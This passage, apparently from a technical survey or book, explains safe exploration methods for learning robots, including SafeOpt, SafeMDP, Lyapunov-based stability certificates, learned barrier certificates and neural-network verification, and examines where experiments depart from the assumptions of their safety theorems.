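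The phrase "95% safe" is ambiguous because it can describe each step or a whole run. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, distinguishes three levels of safety and defines the middle one by a probability for each constraint at each time step. If each step is safe with probability 95% and the steps are independent, the probability that 100 steps are all safe is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A robot that chooses 20 actions a second takes 100 steps in five seconds. Without independence, the probability could be anything from 0, if every run of 100 steps contains at least one unsafe step, to 95%, if the unsafe steps fill 5% of the runs and the other runs have none.

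A *joint* guarantee limits the probability of any accident during the whole run. The *union bound* is a simple way to obtain one. Under this bound, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. For 95% confidence over 100 steps, dividing the permitted 5% risk equally means each step must be safe with probability 99.95%. An hour of walking takes 72,000 steps, and each would have to be safe with probability 99.99993% for the same overall confidence.

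Theorems based on calibrated models do not need this division. With probability 1 − δ, the error bounds are correct for all states, actions and times at once, and in that case every conclusion the agent draws from them is correct too, so δ covers the entire run, however long. In this respect, smoothness-based theorems give a stronger guarantee than a method that limits the risk of each step.

### The dispute over the word

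Papers on smoothness-based methods routinely call their theorems guarantees, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did in their title. *GoSafe* (2021), on a method for tuning robot controllers, uses the word for a proof that, with high probability, the robot violates no constraint. One premise of the proof is that every setting in the initial safe set has a safety margin of at least a Lipschitz constant times a fixed distance. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and Akametalu, 2017) likewise claims "theoretical safety guarantees" from a mixture of probabilistic and worst-case analysis.

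Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of systems from explicit models, tend to be stricter. Krasowski and colleagues accept the phrase "probabilistic guarantees", but for provable safety they require a *conformant* model, which covers every safety-relevant behavior the real system might show. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), contrast verified models with "conjectures or assumptions". On this view, calling a theorem a guarantee when nobody has checked its premises invites people to trust a robot that may not satisfy them.

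Shields and verified controllers are also only as good as their models. Fulton and Platzer write that verification gives high confidence "only if reality matches the verified model". They trained a simulated car to follow another, restricting it to actions that a machine-checked proof had shown to be safe. With an accurate model, the trained car did not crash from any of 12,848 starting conditions, though it usually fell too far behind. With ordinary learning, it crashed from more than 10,000. When the researchers occasionally shifted the restricted car's relative position in a way that the model did not include, it crashed from between 3 and 7 of the starting conditions, depending on the length of training.

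Neither side can offer an unconditional guarantee, but both can test their premises against observations. Fulton and Platzer's program compares each observed movement with the equations of motion, and treats a mismatch as a sign that the proof no longer applies. A program could test a smoothness bound similarly. Suppose L is supposed to be 1.5, but the robot goes from a lean of 10 degrees to 8, and from 10.5 degrees to 9.5. The slope between the two measurements is 3, so the bound is false. Either check can show that a premise is false, but not that it holds in states the robot has not visited. Both checks may also come too late, because the worn gear gives no sign of trouble until it slips.

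The two approaches even use the same reasoning when the correct model is unknown. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Fulton and Platzer, the agent starts with several candidate models, takes only actions that are safe in all of them, and discards any model that its observations contradict. The proof requires that one candidate be correct. A Lipschitz bound L defines infinitely many candidates, namely all functions that fit the measurements and are nowhere steeper than L. If worlds A and B are both candidates, the robot never leans past 10 degrees under either approach.

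Physical models have more evidence behind them than smoothness bounds do. Equations of motion predict the next state fairly precisely, so every step tests them, whereas a bound of 1.5 is compatible with a wide range of results. Engineers can also check parts of a physical model without taking the robot near a ledge, for instance by weighing the robot and testing its motors on a bench. A smoothness bound can have the same support if engineers compute it from the equations. For example, gravity contributes (g/l) sin θ to the angular acceleration of a frictionless pendulum of length l, and this term changes by at most g/l per radian. But Berkenkamp and colleagues also need a bound for the part of the dynamics that their physical model gets wrong, and they have no equations for that part.

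### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that any AI system counts as guaranteed safe if it has three components. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, a *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model. That guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. The specification should express the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen.

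A smoothness assumption contributes most to the world model and nothing to the specification, which people have to write themselves. Given accurate measurements, a valid Lipschitz bound yields a range that is certain to contain the next state, which is the kind of overestimate the definition requires. The resulting theorems can then serve as the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure belongs at level 9.

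The assumption gives no reason to believe that L is large enough. On a separate 0-to-5 scale for world models, level 3 requires human experts to audit the model fully, and level 4 requires formal verification that it is a sound abstraction of physical laws. A bound computed from audited equations might qualify, but a guess would not. A bound on the robot's own dynamics also falls short of the requirement to cover all relevant effects, because it would not account for a person who steps onto the platform.

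Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can also include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of 0.1% and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

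A Lipschitz constant that is too small stays too small for the whole run. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their constant L is valid, and the theorem gives a 95% probability of safety if it is. They can then be at least 85.5% confident that their robot will stay safe. Cutting the theorem's failure probability from 5% to one in a million would raise this lower bound only to just under 90%.

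Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest watching the system as it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate. Switching the system off may be dangerous, as with a self-driving car in motion, so the system needs a trustworthy backup. Fisac and Akametalu built such a safeguard for a quadrotor drone. Their controller takes over when new observations reduce confidence in the safety analysis. The drone learned to fly without crashing and retreated from a strong disturbance introduced in flight. A robot on a ledge would need a backup that still works when a gear slips.

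### Two ways to lack a guarantee

Some methods have no safety theorem and are supported only by test results. Others have a theorem, but no one has verified that its assumptions hold for the machine in question. More mathematics could supply a missing theorem, but verifying the assumptions requires evidence about the machine.

A project can have a safety theorem and still depend on tests. Mestres and colleagues report that their experiments with a humanoid robot and a small drone do not meet some of their theorem's assumptions, so the theorem does not establish that those robots are safe. A theorem also does not establish safety when a programmer guesses the smoothness bound it requires, and only experiments can show how the guess affects the accident rate. Methods that do not assume smoothness still need other assumptions. For example, conformal methods, which set error bounds from past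 prediction errors, rely on an assumption about how new data relate to old.

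## Extending a set of safe states from measurements nearby

Many methods for safe exploration rest on one short calculation. Let g(x) be the safety score of a state or motor setting x, and call x safe if g(x) is at least a threshold h. Suppose the agent measures a score of y at x, with noise no larger than E. The true score is then at least y − E. If g has Lipschitz constant L, the score at another point x′, a distance d away, can be lower by at most L d, so

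g(x′) ≥ y − E − L d.

The right-hand side is at least h whenever

d ≤ (y − E − h)/L.

Every point within this radius is safe, including points the agent has never tried.

With y = 0.9, E = 0.1, h = 0 and L = 2, the radius is 0.4. The agent can move 0.4 away, measure again and repeat the calculation there. If the new measurement is 0.7, the new radius is 0.3, and the safe set extends to a distance of 0.7 from the starting point. If the new measurement is 0.1, the new radius is zero and the safe set does not grow.

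If the true constant is instead 4, the score can fall from 0.8 to 0 within a distance of 0.2, and points beyond that may be unsafe. An agent that assumes L = 2 still treats every point within 0.4 as safe, although the score at that distance could be as low as −0.8. In two dimensions, three quarters of the disc it treats as safe lies more than 0.2 from x and may be unsafe. The agent cannot detect the error from the measurement at x, because that measurement is consistent with both constants.

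### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm built on this calculation. It searches a finite set of options for the one with the highest score, without trying any option that scores below h. One application in the paper is choosing electrode settings to stimulate an injured spinal cord, where a bad setting can be painful. Trying one option does not limit which option the algorithm can try next.

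SafeOpt uses Gaussian process regression to compute an interval for each option's score, from a lower bound l(x) to an upper bound u(x). The lower bound takes the place of y − E. The algorithm also intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the intervals never widen. Each round has four steps:

1. SafeOpt adds to the safe set every option x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.
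2. It finds the *expanders*, the safe options that could enlarge the set. An option x is an expander if a true score as high as u(x) would certify at least one new option.
3. It finds the *maximisers*, the safe options that could still be the best. Their upper bounds are at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
4. Among the expanders and maximisers, it measures the option with the widest interval and updates the regression.

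Suppose h = 0 and L = 2, and the option at position 0 has an interval from 0.8 to 1.0. Every option up to 0.4 is then safe. If the option at 0.3 has an interval from 0.2 to 1.2, it is an expander, because a score of 1.2 would certify options up to 0.9. It is also a maximiser, because its upper bound of 1.2 is above 0.8, the lower bound at 0. Its interval is five times as wide as the one at 0, so of these two options SafeOpt measures the one at 0.3.

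The expanders matter because SafeOpt may have to measure mediocre options before it can reach good ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the safe option with the highest upper bound. That rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-scoring options at the edge of the safe set that had to be measured before the set could grow.

The theorem about SafeOpt has these premises:

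- The initial safe set contains at least one option, and every option in it is safe.
- The score function is Lipschitz continuous with the constant L that the algorithm uses.
- Its squared RKHS norm, for the kernel that the algorithm uses, is at most a known number B.
- The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and never exceeds a known bound.
- The confidence multiplier is √(2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)), where t counts the measurements and γ_t is the maximum information gain.

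If all of these hold, every option that SafeOpt measures is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same probability, it also identifies, after a finite number of measurements, an option whose score is within ε of the best it could safely have reached. It needs more measurements when the reachable set is larger or ε is smaller.

The safety half of the proof uses the fact that, with probability 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true scores. When they do, an option x′ that passes step 1 because of an option x already in the set scores at least l(x) − L d(x, x′), which is at least h. The initial options are safe by assumption, so every option added later is safe too. The proof relies on the norm bound to make the intervals valid and on L to extend safety from one option to its neighbours, so an error in either can let in an unsafe option.

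Sui and colleagues point out that a program can also certify an option from that option's own lower bound l(x′), without using L. Safety then depends entirely on the kernel and the norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues instead propose a variant that is safe without a norm bound.

The multiplier in the theorem is very large. It is already 136 at the first measurement with B = 1, δ = 0.05, a noise level of 0.1 and a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of used a guessed multiplier instead. The theorem does not apply to guessed multipliers, and using them led to accidents in Fiedler and colleagues' tests.

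Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recordings of how the muscles of rats with spinal injuries responded to 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt very rarely chose an option below the threshold, while an algorithm that ignored safety soon chose one. The data had already been recorded, so the algorithm's choices put no animal at risk.

### When the agent has to travel

SafeOpt can jump between settings, but a rover has to drive through the places in between, and it may drive into a crater that it cannot climb out of. Turchetta and colleagues' SafeMDP algorithm adapts SafeOpt to this problem. As in SafeOpt, the safety score is unknown, but its Lipschitz constant and a bound on its norm are known. The agent also knows exactly where each action leads.

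SafeMDP certifies a state's score the same way SafeOpt does, but adds two requirements. The agent must be able to reach the state in one action from the existing safe set, and it must be able to return to that set through certified states. A flat crater floor can fail the second requirement because the agent may be unable to climb back out. The agent then follows the shortest certified path to the most uncertain expander and takes a measurement there.

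The theorem has the same premises as SafeOpt's and also requires that safe paths connect all states in the initial safe set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the agent's route is safe, including those it only passes through. After a finite number of measurements, the agent has also certified everything it could safely reach, up to the accuracy ε.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a map of a real area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. The simulated rover moved one metre at a time in any of four directions. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 degrees as a precaution. Because the safety score was the signed difference in height between neighbouring squares, the same slope could be safe to descend and unsafe to climb.

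In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action. A version without the return requirement soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version without the slope limit drove across the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe action, as did an agent that moved at random. A safe version that ignored expanders covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

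The experiment showed that each ingredient is useful, but it did not test the theorem. The program used a fixed multiplier of 2, which is meant to keep each round safe rather than the whole run. It certified slopes from the regression's intervals and used L only to find expanders. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the regression's parameters so that the rover stayed safe while still exploring a reasonable amount. Tuning them this way on a rover in unmapped terrain would involve taking risks.

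### Cheaper estimates

The computation required for standard Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Murali and colleagues replaced it with the *Nadaraya-Watson estimator*, a weighted average of all measurements within a distance λ of a state. The program stores running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals for states within λ of it. The work per update therefore stays constant as data accumulate.

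The error bound for this average is Lλ, the most that the true score at a measured point can differ from the score at the state in question, plus a noise term that shrinks with more data. In their test on an artificial grid of 400 states, Murali and colleagues used L = 0.08, λ = 1, a noise level of 0.04 and δ = 0.05. With these values, the bound is 0.33 after one nearby measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below Lλ = 0.08.

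This approach needs no norm bound, and the safety theorem otherwise resembles SafeMDP's. But the algorithm uses L for the error bound and then again for the radius, so both are wrong if L is too small.

On Martian terrain data, the new algorithm's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds and had no violations, while a Gaussian process method took 10.73 seconds and had one. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified states for the new algorithm and 674 for the Gaussian process method. The map was a 40-by-40 grid with only 1,600 cells, so these cannot be counts of different cells in one map. The Gaussian process method was also set to stop expanding its safe set early, which accounts for some of the difference. For the Martian data, the researchers kept the value of L from the artificial grid, and a run without violations does not show that this value was valid for the terrain. The new algorithm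 also needs more measurements, so a rover would have to drive more.

### Actions with random results

On sand or ice a rover may skid, so one action can have several results. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for this if the agent knows the probability of each result. The safety function is still unknown, but its RKHS norm is bounded, so it has a Lipschitz bound.

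A rover that skids may not be able to follow a planned path home, so Shinde and colleagues instead require every state in the safe set to have an action with some chance of bringing the agent closer to the previous safe set and no chance of taking it out of the certified states. If there are finitely many states, an agent that keeps taking these actions will return with probability 1, but this may take arbitrarily long. Before the agent tries to reach a new state, every other state where it might land must also meet this condition.

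The experiments used eight maps and a robot that moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The robot reached its goal in all 80 runs without entering an unsafe state. An earlier method that assumed predictable movement entered unsafe states in 65% of its runs. Eighty safe runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3.7% per run.

A second version handles continuous positions, where the agent also passes through states between those it has checked. If two checked states are a distance d apart and both exactly at the safety limit, the score between them can be worse than the limit by up to L d/2, so the planner needs a margin of that size. This version no longer requires a way back, because complicated sets are hard to track in a continuous space. In 425 runs it reached the goal 70% of the time and violated the limit 6.8% of the time,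 compared with 42% and 50% for the earlier method. When the program lowered its confidence multiplier each time it ran out of targets, successes rose to 88% and violations to 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen regression parameters, which encode how smooth the safety function is.

In another test, a simulated robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. The agent did not know how the containers would respond, so the designers modelled this uncertainty as random movement with a variance they chose. With the smaller of two variances, the arm succeeded in 82% of 55 runs and tipped a container too far in 3.6%. With the larger variance, it succeeded in 76% and never tipped a container too far. The earlier method tipped a container too far in 51% of runs. A real arm then moved through two arrangements of weighted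 crisp tubes without toppling any.

### When the dynamics are unknown

The robot on the platform has to learn how it responds to its motors. In 2019, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, addressed this kind of problem by putting the smoothness assumption on the dynamics themselves. Their agent does not know f, but it knows two constants, one for changes of state and one for changes of action:

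d(f(s, a), f(s′, a)) ≤ L_s d(s, s′)

d(f(s, a), f(s, a′)) ≤ L_a d(a, a′)

A state counts as safe if the agent can be certain, from the constants and the transitions it has observed, that it can return to the initial safe set. This definition needs no safety score and directly excludes irrecoverable states. But a state that breaks a rule would also count as safe if the agent could be certain of returning from it, so designers would have to exclude such states themselves.

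Each observation limits where untried actions can lead. If action a′ in state s′ led to s″, then action a in state s must lead to a state within L_s d(s, s′) + L_a d(a, a′) of s″. For the leaning robot with L_s = 1.5, if an action took it from 10 degrees to 8, the same action at 10.5 degrees must take it to between 7.25 and 8.75. If that action has also taken it from 11 degrees to 9, the result must also lie between 8.25 and 9.75, which narrows the range to 8.25 to 8.75.

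The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It adds to the safe set every state that has an action whose possible results all lie in the set already, and continues until it can add no more.
2. It considers the states it can get to by repeating known transitions, and the actions there whose possible results are all safe. For each action, it estimates how many possible results the new observation would rule out across all states and actions, and divides by the number of moves required.
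3. It goes to the state with the best ratio, takes the action and records the result.

Step 1 is sound because the agent already knows how to return from any state the action could lead to. Only the last action of each trip has an uncertain result. The bounds have no failure probability, so if the dynamics are deterministic, the observations are exact and both constants are valid, the agent never enters a state from which it cannot return.

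Bıyık and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulated worlds, each with a robot that jumps along a line. In the first, Muddy Jumper, the robot can jump up to 12 units. The ground is dry between −3 and 3. Further out, mud shortens the jumps more and more, and the robot cannot move once it is 9 or more units from zero. The equations give L_s = 3 and L_a = 1.

In this world, a single observed transition is enough to certify a new position as safe. A jump of −3 from position 3 lands at 0. From position 4, the same jump must land within 3 units of 0, which is inside the initial safe set, so position 4 is safe. The mirror-image jump certifies −4. Repeatedly redoing the calculation with the enlarged safe set extends it to nearly 4.5 without any new observation. To extend it further, the robot has to try jumps from the newly certified positions.

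An agent that jumped at random got stuck in the mud after a few actions, while agents that took only certified actions did not. Among these, the full algorithm was the most efficient. An agent that always chose the action it expected to enlarge the safe set most did well at first, but then fell behind even the one that chose certified actions at random.

In the second world, Hilly Jumper, the robot makes jumps of at most 0.3 units and cannot return if it strays onto ground that is too steep. The full algorithm was again the most efficient, though no method certified the whole safe region, from −6.6 to 6.6, within 600 actions. The agent that maximised immediate growth reached −6.2 on one side but only 1.7 on the other. It stayed near the far limit from its 220th action to the end of its 2,000-action run. The agent that jumped at random did not crash here either, because its jumps were short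 and much of the ground sloped back towards the centre, so this test is better evidence about efficiency than about safety.

In both worlds the researchers could work out the constants from the equations, which is impossible when f is really unknown. They note that learning the constants during exploration would remove the certainty. The theorem applies to finite sets of states, but these worlds are continuous, and the program worked with samples of their states. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, a robot with six state variables has a trillion states. Gaussian process models are one way to reduce the computation, and Berkenkamp and colleagues use them to learn unknown dynamics while keeping a controller stable.

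### Safe regions behind unsafe ones

These methods let an agent enlarge a small safe set without an accident, as long as their assumptions hold. But however long the agent explores, it cannot reach safe states that lie beyond an unbroken belt of unsafe ones. If L is a valid Lipschitz constant and h is the safety threshold, the score at a measured point x is less than h + L d(x, z) for any unsafe point z, so the certified radius around x is smaller than the distance to z. Each certified disc therefore contains no unsafe points, and neither one disc nor a chain of overlapping discs can cross the belt.

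This often matters little for a rover, since it could not have driven across the belt anyway. It matters more when engineers tune a controller, because the best settings may lie beyond a range that makes the robot fall. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best option it could safely reach, not the best option overall. Engineers can get around the problem if they know a safe setting on the far side and include it in the initial safe set. Analogies of the kind Roderick and colleagues use can also link distant places, but both remedies require knowledge that a smoothness bound does not provide.

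Narrow passages can also block the agent. Suppose the options lie on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, the agent can learn scores to within 0.1, and L = 2. To certify the next option along a passage, the present one must score at least 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3 above the threshold. In the middle of a safe passage between two unsafe areas, the score can exceed the threshold by at most twice the distance to either side, which equals the passage's width, so the passage must be at least 0.3 wide. If cautious engineers set L to 4 although the true constant is 2, the required score rises to 0.5 above the threshold and the minimum width to 0.5. The agent is no less safe, but it can no longer get through passages between 0.3 and 0.5 wide or explore any safe region beyond them.

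## Keeping a learned controller stable

The agent of Bıyık and colleagues stays safe by making sure that it knows a way back before each experiment. It doesn't need a planned route if it has a controller that returns the system to a goal, but it then needs to know how far from the goal the controller can do this.

### A pendulum and a bowl

Suppose a motor has to keep a pendulum balanced upright, and its maximum torque is half the torque gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. Gravity's torque is proportional to the sine of the pendulum's angle from upright, so beyond 30 degrees the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum, which falls unless it is already swinging back up. Even at 20 degrees, the motor may be unable to stop the pendulum if it is falling fast.

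The *region of attraction* of a controller is the set of starting states from which it brings the system to its goal. A better controller might bring some of the states outside the region to the goal. Control engineers can't find the region by following every trajectory forever, so they use a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. It is like height in a bowl with the goal at the bottom. The *level set* V(c) contains all states with v ≤ c, which is the part of the bowl at or below height c.

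If each step under the controller lowers v from every state in V(c) except the goal, a system that starts in V(c) stays there, because V(c) contains every state where v is at most c. If the dynamics are also Lipschitz continuous, the system converges to the goal, so all of V(c) lies in the region of attraction. Checking a single step from each state in V(c) is therefore enough to establish long-run stability.

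The angle alone would not work as v, because a pendulum that is exactly upright but moving has an angle of zero, and the angle will grow before the motor can reduce it. A suitable v must combine angle and speed. For mechanical systems, energy is often a good candidate. Another is the total penalty that the controller will receive from a state onwards. If every step spent away from the goal carries a penalty, the remaining total falls at each step by that step's penalty. With a poor candidate, the check fails in more places and certifies a smaller region, so a poor choice does not endanger the system.

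### From a grid to every state

Berkenkamp and colleagues apply this check to partly unknown dynamics f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where x is the state, u the action, h the known physical model and g its unknown error. The agent has to learn g from noisy measurements, but the system itself is deterministic. Their safety theorem has these premises:

- The dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous in the 1-norm, with known constants L_f and L_π.
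- The learned model is calibrated, with error bound βσ and failure probability δ.
- The designers have a Lyapunov function v with Lipschitz constant L_v.

Learning also requires an initial policy that is stable in a small region around the goal. Engineers can often design one from the model h, since most physical models are accurate near the goal and less accurate further away.

The agent does not know the next state exactly, so it does not know the next value of v either. If the model predicts the next state μ, the true next state is within βσ of it, and v there is at most v(μ) + L_v βσ. Call this upper bound U(x). The agent would like to confirm that U(x) < v(x) at every state in V(c), but there are infinitely many. It checks a grid instead, chosen so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. The theorem states that if

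U(x) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, with L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v,

at every grid point in V(c), then with probability at least 1 − δ the controller lowers v from every state in V(c), including those between grid points.

The margin L_Δv τ covers the worst that can happen between grid points. Take a state x and its nearest grid point x̂, at most τ away:

1. The starting heights v(x) and v(x̂) differ by at most L_v τ.
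2. Since the policy and the dynamics are both smooth, the next states are at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ apart, and their heights differ by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ.

In the worst case, x starts at a lower value of v than x̂ and lands at a higher one, so the two differences add up. If v falls by more than their sum in the step from x̂, it must also fall in the step from x.

If L_v = 1, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 2, then L_Δv = 1.5 × 3 + 1 = 5.5. For τ = 0.01, v has to fall by more than 0.055 at each grid point, of which 0.045 allows for different landing points and 0.01 for different starting points. The model's uncertainty increases the required fall. With σ = 0.01, the predicted fall must exceed 0.075 if β = 2 and 0.155 if β = 10.

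With these constants, the check cannot succeed close to the goal, because v cannot fall by 0.055 where it is already below 0.055. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle this by treating the initial policy's actions in the initial safe set as already checked.

### The cost of the grid

In a state space with q dimensions, a uniform grid of cells with side s leaves some states at a 1-norm distance of qs/2 from the nearest grid point. Keeping this distance within τ requires s to be at most 2τ/q, so a box of side 2 needs (q/τ)^q cells.

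| State variables q | Cells for τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 |
| 4 | about 26 billion |
| 6 | about 47 million billion |

A coarser grid takes less computation but requires v to fall further at each grid point. With τ = 0.1, four dimensions need only 2.56 million cells, but v must fall by more than 0.55 at each point, which few controllers could achieve near the goal. If engineers double L_Δv as a precaution, they have to halve τ to keep the same margin, which multiplies the number of cells by 16 in four dimensions.

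The computer doesn't have to finish the check in real time, because the system can run on a certified policy for as long as the computer needs to check the next one. Even so, Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that larger systems would need an adaptive grid, with closely spaced points only where necessary.

### Learning inside the bowl

The algorithm enlarges the certified region by repeating four steps:

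1. It adjusts the policy to reduce the expected cost, with a penalty where v might not fall by enough.
2. It finds the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes the check.
3. Among the state-action pairs in V(c) whose next state is sure to be in V(c) too, it picks the one with the most uncertain result. It drives the system to that state with the current policy and tries the action.
4. It updates the Gaussian process with the measurement.

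An experimental action in step 3 may raise v as long as the system lands inside the bowl, because the current policy can lower v again from there. This policy therefore serves as the backup during exploration. The agent has much more freedom to explore than if every action had to bring the system closer to the goal.

A second theorem covers a more idealised version of this loop, in which the agent also uses Lipschitz constants to decide which actions to try. Suppose c = 1 and the agent knows that one state-action pair leads to a height of at most 0.7. With L_v L_f = 1.5, any other pair in V(c) within a distance of 0.2 leads to a height of at most 1, so the agent can try it.

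If the unknown part g has a bounded RKHS norm, then with probability at least 1 − δ the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction, and no experiment takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also found, up to a chosen accuracy, every state-action pair that an ideal explorer with the same prior knowledge could have identified as safe. This ideal explorer uses the same v, so a better Lyapunov function might certify a larger region. The theorem also requires that the agent can drive the system to any state in V(c), which is often impossible in practice.

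### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The physical model h was a linear approximation with too small a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 measurements, the certified region was considerably larger, control had improved, and the pendulum had never fallen. The researchers knew the simulator's equations, so they could confirm that the certified region lay inside the true stable region.

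To run the experiment, they departed from the theory in several ways. Finding the policy with the largest certified region is intractable, so they improved the policy by gradient descent and then computed the region for the resulting policy. This does not affect safety, because the system can return to the previous policy if the new region is smaller. They chose experiments using the Gaussian process's intervals, without Lipschitz constants, and gave up the guarantee about how much the agent would explore. They also used local Lipschitz constants for v.

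They fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value made learning slow, and this change does affect safety. They write that the decrease condition then holds with high probability "per-state, rather than jointly over the state space". The argument that the system stays in the bowl requires it to hold jointly, because v must fall at every state in V(c). Suppose V(c) contains 10,000 grid points and the error bound at each has a 2% chance of being too small. On average, 200 of the bounds are then too small. Most of these errors may be harmless because v falls by a wide margin there, but a single state near the rim from which v rises can let the system out.

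No theorem therefore guarantees that V(c) in the experiment is a region of attraction with probability 1 − δ, or that the whole learning run is safe with that probability. Extending the result from grid points to the states between them is still valid if the Lipschitz constants and the error bounds at the grid points are correct. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that their practical algorithm keeps its safety guarantee, which is true if β has its theoretical value but not if it is 2. The experiment still gives a good result on one simulated system with two state variables.

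### Certificates learned by neural networks

A Lyapunov function establishes more than safety requires, because a robot can be safe without settling at a goal. A *barrier certificate* establishes safety without requiring the robot to settle. It is a function b that is at least zero at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state. Whenever b is at least zero at one state, it must also be at least zero at the next. b therefore never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

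Luo and Ma, in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), trained a neural network to serve as b, together with the policy and a learned model of the dynamics. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts from a safe policy that earns almost no reward. Their formula for b satisfies the conditions on the starting state and the unsafe states whatever the network's weights are. To enforce the condition on next states, CRABS searches for states where b is at least zero but could become negative at the next step according to the model, then adjusts the network to remove these violations. While exploring, the agent tries slightly random variations of its policy and falls back on the certified policy if none of them is sure to keep b at or above zero.

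Luo and Ma used four simulated tasks with two to four state variables, three of which reward the agent for going close to danger. In one, a pole on a cart has to swing as far as possible without passing about 86 degrees. CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs on each task. The four other algorithms typically had hundreds, and even on the simplest pendulum task they needed at least 80 unsafe runs. CRABS earned less reward on two of the tasks than an ordinary algorithm with no safety mechanism. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a safe region they had designed by hand from intuition, CRABS had many violations.

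Searching for violations avoids the computation a grid requires, but it can miss a violation because the search, even when started from many places, may stop at a local maximum instead of the worst state. With a grid, the Lipschitz bound also covers the states between the points. Luo and Ma's argument for safety also assumes that the learned model is calibrated, but they call calibration an open problem and approximate it by training several neural networks and treating the spread of their predictions as the range of possible results. All the networks learn from the same data, so they can make the same wrong prediction about states the agent has not visited.

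Wang and Zhu make a similar criticism in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, writing that CRABS "cannot rigorously verify the accuracy of a learned barrier certificate" because the certificate and the model are both deep neural networks, which are hard to analyse together. A flawed certificate may trigger the backup policy too late or not at all. CRABS completed only about 10 episodes a day on Wang and Zhu's benchmarks, so they left it out of their comparison and could not measure how often such failures happen.

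### Verifying a learned certificate

To verify a certificate, a program has to prove an inequality, such as v(x) − v(f(x, π(x))) > 0, at every state in a region. Earlier tools often used *SMT solvers*, which search for a counterexample to a logical formula and prove the formula if none exists, but these solvers become slow as the networks grow. Many newer tools compute bounds that hold over a whole box of states at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one such program, explains this approach.

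A small example shows the advantage over a uniform grid. Suppose the program has to prove that F(x) = x² − x + 0.3 is positive for all x between 0 and 1. The slope of F is never steeper than 1 on this interval, so a grid method can use L = 1. Because the smallest value of F is only 0.05, the grid needs ten cells. A bounding program can instead use the fact that x² is never below its tangent line at 0.5, which is x − 0.25. Substituting this line gives F(x) ≥ (x − 0.25) − x + 0.3 = 0.05, which proves that F is positive on the whole interval in one step.

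For a neural network, the program replaces each nonlinear operation with straight lines above and below it and combines them into a single linear bound. If the bound is too loose to decide the question, the program splits the box in two and tries again on each half, where straight lines fit better. It splits boxes only where necessary, so they form a grid similar to the adaptive one that Berkenkamp and colleagues wanted. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If the time limit passes before the program finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

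The goal is also a problem, because v cannot fall any further there. Li and colleagues describe fixing this by either allowing a tiny tolerance or excluding a small area around the goal. If the area is excluded, the proof shows that the system enters it and stays there, which is usually enough for safety.

Researchers can also train certificates to be easier to verify by making the verifier's bounds part of the training objective. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, verification was five times faster for certificates trained this way than for those trained on counterexamples. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports that similar bounds outperformed SMT-based tools and worked for much larger networks.

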